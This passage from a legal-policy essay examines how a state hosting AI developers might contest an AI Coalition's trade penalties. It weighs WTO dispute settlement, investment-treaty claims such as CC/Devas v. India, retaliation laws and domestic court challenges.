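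It is unclear which institutions could handle a dispute under the e-commerce agreement. At the General Council in July 2026, Pakistan objected to using the WTO's Secretariat and Director-General for an agreement that members had not accepted into WTO law, and India asked what the institutional basis was. The United States said the deal was not a WTO agreement, as Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) recounts. The participants circulated written answers in September. Until members settle the matter, a haven that won under the agreement probably could not use the WTO's system of authorized retaliation to enforce the result.

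### Can the haven's companies sue for themselves?

Investment treaties let foreign investors bring claims directly against a government, and tribunals can award money for past losses. If the haven and the Coalition state had such a treaty, a haven firm that had built a data centre or opened a subsidiary in the Coalition state could argue that penalty A had destroyed its investment. A firm that only sold access from abroad would probably have no investment to protect. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, began such a claim in 2022 after Sweden kept its equipment out of 5G networks.

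*CC/Devas v. India* (2016) suggests how security might affect the result. Devas, an Indian company with Mauritian shareholders, had agreed to lease satellite capacity for mobile services from the commercial arm of India's space agency. In 2011 the government cancelled the contract, saying it needed the radio spectrum for defence and other public purposes. The shareholders sued under India's treaty with Mauritius, which let India take action "directed to the protection of its essential security interests".

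The tribunal gave India considerable room to define those interests but did not treat the clause as self-judging. A majority found that about 60 percent of the spectrum was for military and paramilitary use, and that the security clause covered this part. The other 40 percent was for railways and other civilian needs, so India had to compensate the investors for it. In 2020 the tribunal set damages at about $111 million plus interest.

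A tribunal could divide penalty A in a similar way. Barring a haven firm's local data centre from serving the army or the power grid might fall within the security clause, while barring it from serving advertising agencies might not. The outcome would also depend heavily on the treaty's wording. Deutsche Telekom, which had also invested in Devas, sued over the same cancellation under India's treaty with Germany. That treaty protected security measures only "to the extent necessary", and India's defence failed altogether.

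Such awards look more valuable than Antigua's right to retaliate, because investors can ask courts in many countries to seize a government's commercial assets. But they can take years to collect. India has resisted enforcement in several countries, and its courts ordered Devas liquidated for fraud. The money would also go to the developer, not the haven. A government that wanted its whole AI industry readmitted would gain only the pressure that a series of claims might put on the Coalition state.

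### Does weak enforcement make the law irrelevant?

A sceptic could fairly conclude that a Coalition led by the United States need not worry much about losing a WTO case. It can keep an adverse ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body, and if the haven somehow obtained a binding ruling, a small economy could do little with it. Naidu describes victory against the United States or the European Union as pyrrhic for most WTO members. That seems about right for the United States acting alone against a small haven.

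That argument is less convincing for the rest of the Coalition. Dozens of likely members have accepted binding appeals under the MPIA, and many care about their compliance record even when complying is difficult. In the EU's recent dispute over palm oil fuel, for example, the European Commission adopted amended rules in April 2026 after the EU lost on several points to Indonesia and Malaysia. The European Parliament objected in July, so the amendments could not take effect in early September as planned, according to *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Indonesia had already asked for permission to retaliate, which the EU opposed. The case shows that the ruling put real pressure on the EU, but also that a government willing to comply may not control its own legislature.

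A haven with a large market, or one that supplies minerals or chips, could do real economic damage by retaliating. WTO rules normally require permission first, but a haven might not wait for it. The European Union and Brazil have passed laws that let them retaliate when an opponent appeals a panel report into the void. If a large haven adopted a similar law, a Coalition state that appealed into the void to protect penalty A could face tariffs on its cars or farm exports within months.

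Domestic courts are a more uneven check. American law bars private parties from challenging a federal measure on the ground that it breaks WTO rules, and the European Court of Justice seldom allows such challenges. But importers can argue that a government has exceeded its powers under national law. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that an emergency powers statute did not authorize the tariffs President Trump had imposed under it. A WTO panel could not have achieved this so quickly. A hospital that lost its AI supplier, or a retailer facing penalty C, could bring a similar case if the Coalition government relied on a loosely worded statute.

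Other governments may also copy a measure that goes unpunished. In March 2026, weeks after the American appeal, the European Commission proposed an Industrial Accelerator Act that would tie public support to "Made in EU" requirements. China complained in a WTO committee the next month. Naidu sees the same design in the proposal as in the American tax credits. The timing does not prove that the appeal encouraged the proposal, which the Commission must have been drafting for some time. An AI Coalition would risk facing a rival group of states that certified one another, listed the Coalition's members as unsafe and shut out their models. The Coalition could complain that the rival's inspections were a sham, but if it had blocked a ruling against itself by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body, it could hardly expect the rival to accept a panel's ruling.
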